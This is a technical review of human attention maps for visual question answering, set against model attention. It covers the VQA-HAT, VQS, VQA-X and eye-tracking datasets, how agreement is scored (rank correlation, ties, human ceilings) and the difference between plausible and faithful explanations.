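# Human attention maps for visual question answering compared with model attention

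## The task, the two kinds of map, and how agreement is scored

In visual question answering (VQA), an AI system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language and must answer in words. People doing this task use only some parts of the image, and many VQA models compute higher weights for some parts than for others. Since 2016, researchers have recorded the parts people use as a human map, a grid over the image with a value in each cell, and have extracted a model map of the same form from the model. Agreement is the similarity of the two maps for the same image and question. Researchers have hoped to learn from it whether models use the same visual evidence as people, and whether models that do so answer better.

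*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) opens with one photograph of a racket game and two questions about it. People concentrated on the floor to answer "What type is the surface?" and on the player and the racket to answer "Which game is being played?" A human map therefore depends on the question as well as the image. A saliency baseline, which predicts where people look when they view an image freely with no question, gives the same map for both questions. Das and colleagues had people make their maps by sharpening parts of a blurred image with the mouse, and released the results as the VQA-HAT dataset. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) used an eye tracker instead.

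The questions in VQA-HAT come from an earlier and much larger collection. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs by asking crowd workers for questions that any person could answer from the picture but that would stump an imaginary "smart robot". Ten other people then answered each question. A system's answer scores min(*k*/3, 1), where *k* is the number of those ten who gave the same answer, so matching one person scores 0.33, matching two scores 0.67, and matching three or more scores 1. In this literature, an answer is therefore correct to the degree that it agrees with what people said.

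The task was hard for the systems of 2016 and is mostly easy for those of late 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary text and image prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models now outscore people on some spatial questions about images. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of the relational questions correctly and people answered 87.2%, though on different subsets.

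### How a 2016 model weights an image

*Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the two models whose attention Das and colleagues later compared with people's. The model works in six steps.

1. The model rescales the image to 448 × 448 pixels and passes it through a convolutional network, a neural network that condenses patches of pixels into lists of numbers describing what they contain. The output is a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels and carries a vector (a list) of 512 numbers.
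2. A second network condenses the question into one vector, and a small layer converts every cell's vector to the same length.
3. For each cell, a learned layer combines the cell's vector with the question's and outputs a single raw score.
4. The softmax function turns the raw scores *s* into weights, *p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), which are all positive and add up to 1. Three cells with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights, and on the 14 × 14 grid they form a model map.
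5. The model multiplies each cell's vector by its weight and adds up the results. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the sum.
6. The model adds this sum to the question vector and uses the total in place of the question for a second pass through steps 3 to 5, with different learned parameters. A final layer then picks one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset.

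Yang and colleagues illustrate the two passes with a question about what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle. The first pass spreads weight over the bicycle, the basket and its contents, and the second narrows it to the dogs in the basket. Adding a third pass did not improve accuracy.

Training uses no human maps and does not otherwise specify where the attention weight should go. Each training example consists of an image, a question and the right answer. The procedure penalises the model for giving the right answer a low probability, and adjusts the learned layers, including the scoring layer of step 3, to raise that probability. The attention weights are an intermediate quantity, and Das and colleagues call it "simply fortuitous" that some of the resulting maps make sense to a person.

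Training also leaves a model considerable freedom in where it puts its attention weights. Every patch of a clay court yields much the same vector, so putting all the weight on one corner gives nearly the same sum as spreading it over the whole court. If the wording of a question gives the answer away, the weights hardly matter. Each cell's vector also carries information from pixels outside its own patch, because it comes out of many stacked layers, so the weight on a cell is only a rough measure of the weight on the pixels beneath it.

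One model can also have several maps. The stacked network produces one at each pass. *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) presents the other 2016 model, which computes image weights three times, once from the question's individual words, once from its phrases and once from the whole question. It uses the same softmax and weighted sum, and it also computes weights for the words. Anyone comparing such a model with people has to choose one map or report all three.

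### Grid features and region features

Both of these models use grid features, which describe equal cells laid over the image regardless of its content. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) objected that a fixed grid forces a trade-off between coarse and fine detail and cuts objects in awkward places. They used region features instead. An object detector proposes boxes around likely objects, drops boxes that largely duplicate a stronger one, and keeps those it can label with enough confidence. Each remaining box gets a vector of 2,048 numbers, the average of the features inside it. As in the grid models, the question and each box's vector give a raw score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model takes a weighted average of the vectors. This model won the 2017 VQA Challenge with 70.3% accuracy,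 and region features became the standard.

The boxes made little difference to accuracy. Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020, *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*) took grid features from a detector trained on the same object labels. They reached 66.27% accuracy, compared with 66.13% for region features, and cut the time per image from 889 to 18 milliseconds. They attribute the earlier success of region features mainly to the detector's training data and to high-resolution input.

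The format matters more for the maps, because boxes overlap and differ in size, and their weights must be converted into a map before any comparison. Jiang and colleagues copied each box's weight to all the pixels inside it, averaged the values where boxes overlapped, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. The resulting maps tend to cover whole objects, as does the blob a person produces by rubbing the mouse over a tennis player. Two equally accurate models may therefore differ in their agreement with people because their units have different shapes, even if neither has learned more about which part of the image bears on the question.

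### Plausibility and faithfulness

People often present a model map as an explanation of the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people will act on it. Their example is a judge who relies on a convincing but false account of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

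Agreement with a human map measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that human judgement and human-made labels reflect what people think the model should do, whereas a faithful explanation has to describe what it did, including when it was wrong. Suppose a model says "grass" for the surface of a clay court because of a hedge in the background. A faithful map would put its weight on the hedge and agree poorly with the human map, while a map that agreed well would not show the cause of the error.

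A model can also answer correctly when its map agrees poorly with the human map. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) describes a method for extracting maps from large vision-language models, which are language models that also take images and write free-form answers. In one example, the question is what type of court a photograph shows. The human map centres on the player, while the model map centres on the orange surface and the lines, and the model correctly answers that the court is clay. Most people would say the model used the better evidence. Shen concludes that agreement with people does not guarantee faithfulness, and that disagreement does not show that the model's evidence is invalid.

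Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical text system whose explanations highlight random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user who trusts the better-looking explanations will make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the output. Similarly, maps that agree with people more often on correctly answered questions would be useful for spotting errors but could still misdescribe how the model works. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, as in the deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the image parts that a map ranks highest and track the model's confidence in its answer.

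This applies to attention weights too. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the weights' faithfulness has to be tested, although some researchers treat them as explanations simply because the model uses them. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which inputs and tasks, since no simplified account of a complex model will be faithful everywhere.

### Rank correlation

Das and colleagues compared maps by Spearman's rank correlation. They scaled the human map and the model map to 14 × 14, ranked the 196 cells in each from most to least weight, and correlated the two lists of ranks. If *d* is the difference between a cell's two ranks, *n* is the number of cells and no two cells tie, the score is

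ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It equals 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six cells are enough to see it at work:

| Cell | Human weight | Human rank | Model weight | Model rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.10 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 |
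| E | 0.06 | 5 | 0.06 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 0.04 | 6 | 0.04 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

Squaring the model's weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.14, 0.72, 0.04, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 (to two decimals), a much more peaked map. The weights keep the same order, so the score does not change. Pearson's correlation, which uses the weights themselves instead of their ranks, falls from 0.59 to 0.45. Such a change is realistic because it has the same effect as doubling every raw score before the softmax, which a single "temperature" setting in the model can do. Das and colleagues chose a measure based on order so that a map's peakedness would not affect the result.

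With that choice, the score can be high even when the person and the model disagree about which cell matters most. In the example, the person relied most on cell A, but the model put more than twice as much weight on B as on A. Swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers the score by the same amount at the bottom of the list as at the top. On a grid of 196 cells, most of which are background, the order of unimportant cells therefore determines much of the score.

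### What ties do to the score

Human maps made by unblurring also contain many ties. A person sharpens only a few areas, and the untouched cells all have the same value, so they can't be ranked against each other. Das and colleagues broke the ties by adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the human maps, far too little to affect any real difference, and averaged the scores over three trials.

No model can predict the order that the noise creates. Suppose a person unblurred only cells A and B of the six, A more than B, and a model ranked A first, B second and the other four in any order. The model's ranking is consistent with the human map, but its score will fall between 0.43 and 1 depending on the noise, and will average 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. In general, if *u* of *n* cells tie at the bottom, the best average score that a model map without ties can get is 1 − (*u*³ − *u*)/(*n*³ − *n*). For the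 196-cell grid, this is 0.88 when half the cells are untouched, 0.58 when three quarters are, and roughly 0.27 when nine tenths are. Averaging over more trials makes the score less variable but doesn't raise this limit.

The usual alternative is to give all tied cells the same average rank. This raises the limits to about 0.94, 0.76 and 0.52. They remain below 1 because a softmax map still ranks cells that are tied in the human map. Two studies that treat ties differently can therefore report different scores for the same maps, and a score of 0.5 may be far from the attainable maximum or close to it.

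### Other measures

Later studies add measures of other features of a map. Many come from saliency research, where the human data are fixations, the points where the eye rests. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) distinguish between measures that use the fixation points directly and measures that first blur them into a continuous map. The usual blur has a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, about the width of the area the eye sees sharply, and changing the blur can shift the scores considerably.

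*Jensen-Shannon divergence* treats the two maps as probability distributions *P* and *Q*. It takes their average *M* and computes ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*). Identical maps score 0 and maps with no cell in common score 1, so a lower score here means more agreement. The score depends heavily on how peaked the maps are. In the six-cell example, squaring the model's weights raises the divergence from 0.05 to 0.18.

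*Normalized scanpath saliency* (NSS) rescales the model map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places people attended to. A score of 0 is chance level, and a score of 1 means the model's values at those places average one standard deviation above the map's mean. With eye tracking, the places are the fixations. An unblurred map has no fixations, so Shen uses the locations in the top 5% of the human map, which would be about ten cells on a 14 × 14 grid. The choice of cut-off can change the score considerably. In the six-cell example, NSS is 0.24 using only the person's top cell and 1.15 using the top two.

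*Overlap*, or intersection over union (IoU), keeps only the strongest cells of each map and divides the area the two selections share by the area they cover together. The score can change even more with the cut-off. In the example, it is 0 for the top cell, 1 for the top two and 0.5 for the top three.

*Area under the curve* (AUC) treats the model map as a classifier of fixated versus other pixels and measures how well it separates them across all thresholds. Chance performance scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Like rank correlation, AUC depends only on the order of the model's values.

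Bylinskii and colleagues found that such measures rank the same saliency models differently. The measures differ in how they penalise missed fixations and false alarms, how they treat small displacements, and whether they correct for centre bias, the tendency of human maps and saliency maps to be strongest in the middle of the image. A claim that one model agrees with people more than another is safest when it holds on several measures.

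### The human ceiling

People's maps for the same question also differ, so the agreement between them, scored with the same measure as the model, serves as the human ceiling. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each of their 1,374 validation questions and found a mean rank correlation of 0.623, while random maps scored 0. Ties lower the ceiling as well as the model scores, because the noise puts the untouched cells of two people's maps into unrelated orders. This makes the ceiling a fairer standard than a perfect 1.

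Agreement between people is still a useful benchmark, but a model could exceed it. Each person's map contains quirks, so a model map that captured only what people have in common could agree with each person's map better than those maps agree with one another. The benchmark also depends on whether a study scores models against single maps or an average. Shen averages at least three people's maps for each question, which cancels some of the quirks. If any two maps correlate at 0.623, another person's map would correlate at roughly 0.72 with the average of three, so the benchmark for averaged maps is higher than the one Das and colleagues reported.

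## Human maps made by unblurring images

Das and colleagues collected the VQA-HAT maps from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a question and a blurred photograph, and dragged the mouse over the parts that would help answer the question. Each pass over a spot made it sharper. The human map records this sharpening, with high values where the worker rubbed a lot and zero where the worker never rubbed. Das and colleagues started with a blurred photograph so that workers would have a rough sense of the scene and could choose sensibly where to sharpen.

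*BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) traces the technique to a 2001 experiment by Gosselin and Schyns, who covered images except for small windows at random places. They worked out which areas people needed to see from how well people could categorise the images. Later researchers let people place the windows themselves, which shows the areas people think they need rather than the areas they do need. In BubbleView, people click on a blurred image to reveal small circles. This captures what people "consciously choose to examine", and Kim and colleagues call the result an importance map, a name that would also suit the VQA-HAT maps.

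### Three versions of the task

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task before collecting the full dataset. In the version without the answer, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and typed an answer. This version was the closest of the three to ordinary VQA, but it produced poor maps. Some workers lightly sharpened large areas while searching, and many stopped too early because they could not know what they had missed. In their example, a photograph shows three players and the question is "How many players are visible in the image?" A worker sharpens an area with two players in it, answers 2, and never uncovers the third, so the answer is wrong and the map lacks part of the evidence. This happened mostly with counting questions and with questions that begin "Is there", where something still under the blur can change the answer.

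In one version, workers were told to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question from the resulting image. They also saw the correct answer, which could affect how long they searched. For example, a worker who knows there are three players will keep looking after finding two.

The last version also showed workers the sharp original image. The task confused them, although the extra information should in principle have made their maps the most accurate. They could see the whole scene and the answer, but had to imagine what a person who had neither would need to see. They probably left out things that seemed too obvious to point out.

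### Can other people answer from the sharpened images?

To choose between the versions, Das and colleagues had a second group of people answer the questions using the partly sharpened images, since people would get the answer wrong if a map revealed too little. The group scored 78.7% on images from the version with the answer, close to the 80.0% that people scored on the original photographs, and Das and colleagues used that version for the dataset.

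Even 80.0% is near the practical maximum, because an answer scores only if it matches what other people typed. Agrawal and colleagues found that people reach 95.8% on yes/no questions but only 72.7% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, where "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. People also get many questions right without any image. They scored 40.8% overall from the question alone, and 57.5% when they also read a caption describing the image. It is therefore more informative to ask how much of the gain from seeing the image survives in the sharpened version:

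| Image shown to the second group | Accuracy | Share of the gain over the question alone | Share of the gain over question and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened without the answer | 75.2% | 88% | 79% |
| Sharpened with the answer | 78.7% | 97% | 94% |
| Sharpened with the answer and the original | 71.2% | 78% | 61% |
| Original photograph | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |

The shares are approximate because Agrawal and colleagues used other questions from the same collection. The best baseline would be people's accuracy on a blurred photograph with nothing sharpened, but this was not one of the four conditions. A caption is a plausible substitute because it also conveys the gist of a scene. By either calculation, people answer almost as well when only the areas marked in the maps made with the answer are sharp as when the whole photograph is. Das and colleagues give no error bars for these accuracies.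 With 1,000 answers per condition, each would have a standard error of up to 1.3 points, so the gap between 78.7% and 80.0% could easily be chance.

The blurred surroundings contribute to this result. The second group could still make out a beach, a kitchen or a green field without sharpening anything, and the map doesn't record what people learned that way. A worker asked "What colour is the sky?" might not need to sharpen any of the image. The values in a map therefore reflect how much fine detail people wanted from each place rather than how much they relied on it. A stronger blur would have produced different maps.

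The result also does not show that people would look at these areas unprompted. Sood and colleagues ran a similar check on eye-tracking maps, and people scored 62.4% on the masked images and 63.9% on the full ones. Gaze maps and unblurred maps of the same image differ, yet both include enough of the image to answer the question, so passing this test cannot establish which regions a person used.

### How the answer and the pay shape the maps

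In the published version of their paper, Das and colleagues acknowledge that the design they chose, which shows workers the answer, is "a verification task as opposed to actual question answering". A worker who already knows that the animal is a cat looks for the cat and uncovers it, while someone who doesn't know may first check a dark shape on the sofa and a bowl on the floor. This search is part of how people answer questions, and showing the answer removes much of it. *AiR* (2020), which presents an eye-tracking dataset, similarly objects that after-the-fact annotation of blurry images may not reflect the attention of people doing the task.

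The instruction also asks workers to choose regions that would inform another viewer, so the map partly reflects what they want to communicate. A worker who recognises a tennis match from the player's posture might still sharpen the racket because it would make the sport clearer to someone else.

Mechanical Turk pays per task, so workers earn more by finishing quickly. Because every stroke takes time, this gives them a reason to sharpen little, as the instructions also ask. Das and colleagues regard this as useful because it discourages workers from sharpening everything, while the second group's accuracy shows that they sharpened enough. The same incentive probably did harm in the version without the answer, where a worker who stopped after finding two players saved time and saw no sign of a mistake.

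Using a mouse also adds some noise. Kim and colleagues note that deciding where to move it is slower than moving the eyes, so people explore less freely than in natural viewing. They also found that separate clicks gave cleaner and more consistent data than the continuous mouse movements in SALICON, a dataset for which people moved a mouse over blurred images without being asked a question. VQA-HAT also uses continuous strokes, so a stroke from one player to another sharpens some of the grass between them.

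### The size of the dataset and the human ceiling

About 800 workers made maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 question-image pairs in the VQA training set and 1,374 of the 121,512 in the validation set. Each training pair has one map. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (Zhang, Niebles and Soto, 2018) reports that each validation pair has three maps, made by different people, for 4,122 in total. Across both sets, workers made about 78 maps each on average.

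Each training pair has only one map, so nobody can tell a worker's mistake from a real feature of how people answer the question. Zhang and colleagues consider such labels partly subjective. For a question about the colour inside a cat's ears, they judged a model's map more accurate than the human one.

The three people who mapped each validation pair all saw the same correct answer, so the human ceiling of 0.623 does not reflect disagreement about the answer. It reflects differences in which evidence they chose and how much of the area around it they unblurred, along with the effect of ties. People who had to find the answer, rather than verify it, would probably have agreed less, given how many incomplete maps that version of the task produced.

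The ceiling also implies that people sharpened at least 28% of the grid on average, though perhaps only lightly in places. When a share *x* of the cells is untouched, ties limit the average score to about 1 − *x*³, so a mean of 0.623 is possible only if the untouched share averages at most 0.72. Workers were told to sharpen as little as possible, so such a large area suggests that their strokes were broad.

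### Necessary and sufficient regions

The instruction to sharpen as few regions as possible assumes that there is a smallest region from which people can answer, but Das and colleagues doubt that anyone can define it. A region is sufficient if a person who sees it can answer correctly, so any larger region that contains it is also sufficient. Their example is a photograph of a cat with the question "What animal is present in the picture?" The area covered by the cat is sufficient, and so are the cat together with the sofa, the half of the photograph that contains the cat, and the whole photograph. A worker who sharpened everything would therefore pass the test with the second group, and only the instruction and the pay discourage this.

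Das and colleagues call finding a region that is both necessary and sufficient, meaning the smallest one that still works, an ill-posed problem in the space of pixels. If someone blacks out random pixels of the cat, people will probably still recognise it. Many different scatterings of pixels would work equally well, so no particular one is necessary. Looking for indispensable parts does not help either, because if the head is enough on its own, and the body and tail are enough without the head, then no part of the cat is indispensable.

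A low agreement score can therefore mean that the person and the model chose different but equally good evidence. Suppose the cat fills 40 of the 196 cells and a human map marks exactly those cells, all equally. If tied cells share their average rank, a model map that marks only six cells of the head has a rank correlation of 0.35 with the human map, while one that marks the whole half of the photograph containing the cat scores 0.51. If the person had marked only the head and the model only the body and tail, the score would be −0.08. Yet a person could name the animal from any of these regions.

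The smallest sufficient region is easier to define when its shape is restricted. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment in which researchers cropped an image or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object. On average, the share of people who succeeded was 0.71 lower for the largest unrecognisable crop than for the smallest recognisable one. People can therefore be very sensitive to losing a little more of an image, and a barely sufficient crop does exist. However, the choice of crop depends on the one-half threshold and can depend on the order of cropping. The procedure also suits a single object better than a question about three players in different parts of a field.

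Das and colleagues do not specify the "semantic space" in which it would be meaningful to ask what is necessary to answer a question. Whole objects are a natural candidate. A photograph with seven outlined objects allows only 127 selections, and for most questions the smallest selection that supports the answer is fairly clear. In two other datasets, people marked objects in this way.

### Marking segments in VQS and VQA-X

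*VQS* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2017) used images from COCO, the collection that supplied the VQA dataset's photographs. People had already outlined the objects in these images. Annotators saw an outlined image with a question and its answer, and ticked the segments that answered the question visually. For the question "Is this street empty?" and the answer "no", the correct segments are the cars.

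The instructions settle many choices that a worker with a blurred image has to make alone. For "What is on the bench next to woman?", annotators had to select the purse and leave out the bench and the woman, although a person needs both to find the purse. For a question about what someone is doing, they had to select everything involved, such as a rider and a motorcycle. For "How many" questions, the number of selected segments had to match the answer, so an annotator following this rule could not overlook the third player. For answers above three, one box around the whole group was enough. Annotators could also draw boxes around things that COCO does not outline, such as a ring or a restaurant's logo.

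Gan and colleagues first tried Mechanical Turk. Workers agreed well on questions about objects and people but were inconsistent on activities, such as which sport people were playing. They also ticked "the full image is needed" and "the question is ambiguous" too often, perhaps because these were the quickest ways to finish. Gan and colleagues replaced the workers with ten students, whom they trained in person and paid by the hour. After an assignment of 100 images, the students met to review their annotations and agree on the right selection for every question. This makes the annotations consistent, but partly through shared conventions, so agreement among these students would not be comparable with the 0.623 measured for people who worked alone.

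VQS covers 96,508 questions about 37,868 photographs. Annotators chose an average of 1.6 segments from 6.7 candidates. Gan and colleagues discarded questions that annotators found ambiguous or thought required the full image. VQS therefore excludes questions about a scene as a whole, for which maps made by unblurring do exist.

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, instead studied how people justify an answer, collecting written reasons as well as marks on the image. Their dataset, VQA-X, has 41,817 written explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. For the question "Can these people arrest someone?", one person explained the answer "yes" with "Because they are Vancouver police", as a banner on their motorcycles showed. A map made by unblurring might show that someone sharpened the banner, but not how they interpreted it.

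For 2,000 of these questions, three Mechanical Turk workers each saw the full photograph, the question and the answer, and outlined the regions that "most prominently justify the answer". Park and colleagues wanted the questions in VQA-X to be worth explaining, so they favoured questions that people thought required someone aged nine or older to answer, and pairs in which the same question has different answers for two similar photographs. These pairs can be used to test whether a map depends on the evidence in the particular photograph or only on the type of question.

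| | VQA-HAT | VQS | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | Blurred image, question, answer | Sharp image with outlined objects, question, answer | Sharp image, question, answer |
| What they did | Sharpened as little as another person would need | Selected the objects that answer the question | Outlined the evidence that best justifies the answer |
| Who did it | About 800 crowd workers | Ten trained students | Crowd workers |
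| Questions with maps | 59,849 | 96,508 | 2,000 |
| Recorded only here | Degrees of sharpening | Which whole objects count, and how many | The reason in words |

Both groups criticise the unblurred maps. Gan and colleagues say the maps are often small and cover parts of objects mixed with background. For "What color is the ball?", a VQS segment follows the edge of the ball, while an unblurred map is only a rough patch. However, the calculation from the human ceiling shows that the sharpened area cannot have been small on average. Both observations can be true if people rubbed hard on a few parts and lightly over much of the surrounding area.

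Park and colleagues add that workers introduce noise whenever they uncover something irrelevant. Asked for the name of a restaurant, a person may look at other buildings before finding the right one, whereas the annotators for their VQA-X dataset would outline only the restaurant. To support this, they compare a few photographs side by side, in which the VQA-X outlines are tighter and contain less irrelevant material. The two datasets overlap too little for a larger comparison. The other buildings are noise in a justification of the answer, but they belong in a record of how the person found it.

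Outlines can also cover more of an image than a person needs to answer a question. A person can tell a ball's colour from a small patch and whether a woman is smiling from her mouth, but the COCO segment covers the whole ball or the whole woman. An outline also gives every part of the object the same value, while an unblurred map can show that someone focused more on the face than the coat.

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on VQA-X, distinguishes explanations that reflect how a decision was made from those that only give evidence for it. It also notes that people's explanations of their decisions need not match their initial reasoning. The VQA-X outlines were designed to justify answers. The VQA-HAT maps resemble them more than the word "attention" suggests, because the workers knew the answer and were selecting evidence for someone else.

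A model's agreement score can change considerably with the dataset. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested had a rank correlation of 0.580 with VQA-HAT and 0.396 with VQA-X. Ties may explain part of the difference. A single VQA-X outline has only two values, inside and outside, and combining three people's outlines adds only a few more, so the highest attainable score differs between the two datasets.

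## Eye tracking as a check on the unblurred maps

Eye tracking avoids two weaknesses of the unblurred maps, because participants can work out the answer themselves and are not selecting evidence for someone else. To make a human map, researchers usually blur each fixation with a Gaussian and add up the results.

### What gaze records and what it misses

People make about three fixations per second, mostly without deciding to, so eye tracking records more of the search for an answer than mouse strokes do. For example, someone counting players will look at a goalpost that resembles a person before rejecting it, and the tracker records that look.

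The tracker does not record why a person looked at something. According to *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a person may fixate on something to identify a target, inspect one of its attributes, reject a distractor, verify a conclusion or return to something already seen. People also look back at a place so that they don't have to remember it. A goalpost that the person looked at and rejected can therefore have as high a value in the map as a player.

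People also use things they don't look at directly. Wang, Qi and Chen (2025) explain in *GazeVLM* that the eye takes in the scene around the centre of gaze coarsely. A gaze map, like an unblurred map, therefore misses what people learn from the gist of a scene.

Gaze can stray from what a person has in mind. Madinei, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tracked the gaze of ten people who asked their own questions about photographs and then clicked on the object they had meant. For ambiguous questions, such as "What is that?" in a room full of objects, gaze was closest to the click around the moment they began to speak. Even then, the median distance was 3.5 degrees, well outside the area of sharp vision, although large objects can account for some of that. Showing the fixations to a vision-language model still raised its accuracy on these questions from 35.2% to 77.2%. The failures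 included cases where people had looked between two doors or had never fixated the chair they asked about.

### AiR-D: separate maps for right and wrong answers

AiR-D, the dataset released with *AiR*, was the first eye-tracking dataset for VQA. Its questions come from GQA, where software generated them from templates and lists of the objects in each photograph. To get questions that require searching the image, the researchers kept only photographs with at least 16 recorded relationships between objects, and only questions whose relevant objects covered no more than 4% of the image, or about 8 cells of a 14 × 14 grid. One researcher then selected 1,422 questions about 987 images by hand, checking that each question had a single correct answer.

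Twenty people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read each question for as long as they liked, saw the image for three seconds, saw the question again and answered aloud. On average, they answered 77.64% correctly and made about ten fixations per image. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) later added a test set of 406 harder questions, on which people scored 65.42%. They keep the gaze data for this set private so it can serve as a benchmark.

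Because the same people provided the gaze and the answers, each question can have separate maps for correct and incorrect answers. Of the 1,422 questions, 934 received both. One question asks whether there is a bag to the left of the girl wearing jeans. People who answered correctly looked at the jeans, the girl and the bag, while those who answered incorrectly were drawn to a conspicuous skirt. A single map would mix relevant regions with distracting ones, so a model could match it partly by attending to the distractions. VQA-HAT can't be divided this way because its workers were given the answer.

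The two groups made almost the same number of fixations (10.12 and 10.27) and had nearly identical centre bias, so the people who answered wrongly had not simply looked around less. But the maps for wrong answers are noisier. If all 20 people answered every question, the accuracy figures imply that on the 934 mixed questions, about 7 people contributed to the average map for wrong answers and about 13 to the map for right ones. This alone would make the maps for wrong answers agree less with any model.

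### VQA-MHUG: gaze on the image and the question

For VQA-MHUG, Sood and colleagues used the second version of the VQA dataset, which contains questions people wrote about ordinary photographs. They chose 3,990 question-image pairs that were easy for people but difficult for two existing models, and spread them over 12 types of reasoning, such as counting, reading and recognising colours. Forty-nine people took part, and three viewed each pair, giving 11,970 recordings. The tracker measured eye position 2,000 times per second with an average error of 0.62 degrees.

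Participants read the question on one screen and then viewed the image on another, with no time limit on either. The dataset therefore also includes gaze on the words of the question, which earlier VQA datasets lack. Researchers can compare this gaze with the weights that many models compute for words. But participants couldn't look back at the question while viewing the image, so the recordings don't show which word led them to look at which object.

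The human map for each pair is the average of its three recordings, whether or not the answers were right. For 79.6% of the pairs, the answer most participants gave also appears among the VQA dataset's answers. For the remaining fifth, the map may largely come from people who misread the question, missed something or chose an unusual word. The eye-tracking dataset records whether each answer was correct, but with only three people per pair, separate maps for correct and incorrect answers would often be based on one person's recording.

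In the masking check by Sood and colleagues, people did almost as well on masked images (62.43%) as on full ones (63.87%), but the check used only 300 images and two new participants. With 300 to 600 answers, the standard error is 2 to 3 points, so masking might have lowered accuracy by more than five points or not at all. The two participants may also be better or worse than average at the task. A stronger check would include control masks of the same size, such as a window in the middle of every image, because questions are often about central objects.

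### How closely the human datasets agree

Sood and colleagues also compared their VQA-MHUG maps with three other datasets by rank correlation. For VQA-HAT and SALICON, they used question-image pairs that the datasets share. AiR-D has no images in common with VQA-MHUG, so they showed 195 of its questions and images to their own participants. They also correlated each dataset with an artificial map of a single central spot.

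| Dataset | Method | Task | Pairs compared | Correlation with VQA-MHUG | Correlation with a central spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-MHUG | Gaze | Answer a question | 3,990 | 0.769 (between participants) | 0.473 |
| AiR-D | Gaze | Answer a question | 195 | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON | Mouse | View freely, no question | 1,134 | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse | Mark evidence for a known answer | 410 | 0.612 | 0.339 |

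The two gaze datasets agree best, although they were collected with different equipment and time limits. Sood and colleagues take this as a sign that their data are comparable in quality to AiR-D, and note that both mouse datasets correlate less well with gaze.

VQA-HAT's last place means less than it seems to, because each of its maps comes from one person, while an AiR-D map pools up to 20 people and a SALICON map about 60. Pooling cancels out most individual differences. If two sources differed only by random noise, single maps from each would correlate at about the square root of the product of the two sources' internal agreement. For VQA-MHUG and VQA-HAT, this limit is √(0.769 × 0.623) = 0.69, and the observed correlation of 0.612 is 88% of it. For a nearly noise-free pooled map, the limit is √0.769 = 0.88. AiR-D reaches 81% of that limit and SALICON reaches 72%.

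These percentages are rough because they assume that the internal figures compare single maps, and because VQA-HAT's 0.623 comes from a larger set of questions. If the comparison used averages of VQA-HAT's three maps per question, its share would fall to about 77%, below AiR-D's but still above SALICON's. Either way, maps made by marking evidence for a question are closer to the gaze of people answering it than maps of mouse movements made without a question.

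Ties also put VQA-HAT at a disadvantage, because the untouched cells of an unblurred map all have the same value and their order can't add to the agreement between two people. In a gaze map, each fixation is drawn as a Gaussian blob with no hard edge, so even distant cells are ranked by how far they are from a fixation. Two people who look at the same object will therefore largely agree on the ranking of the background too.

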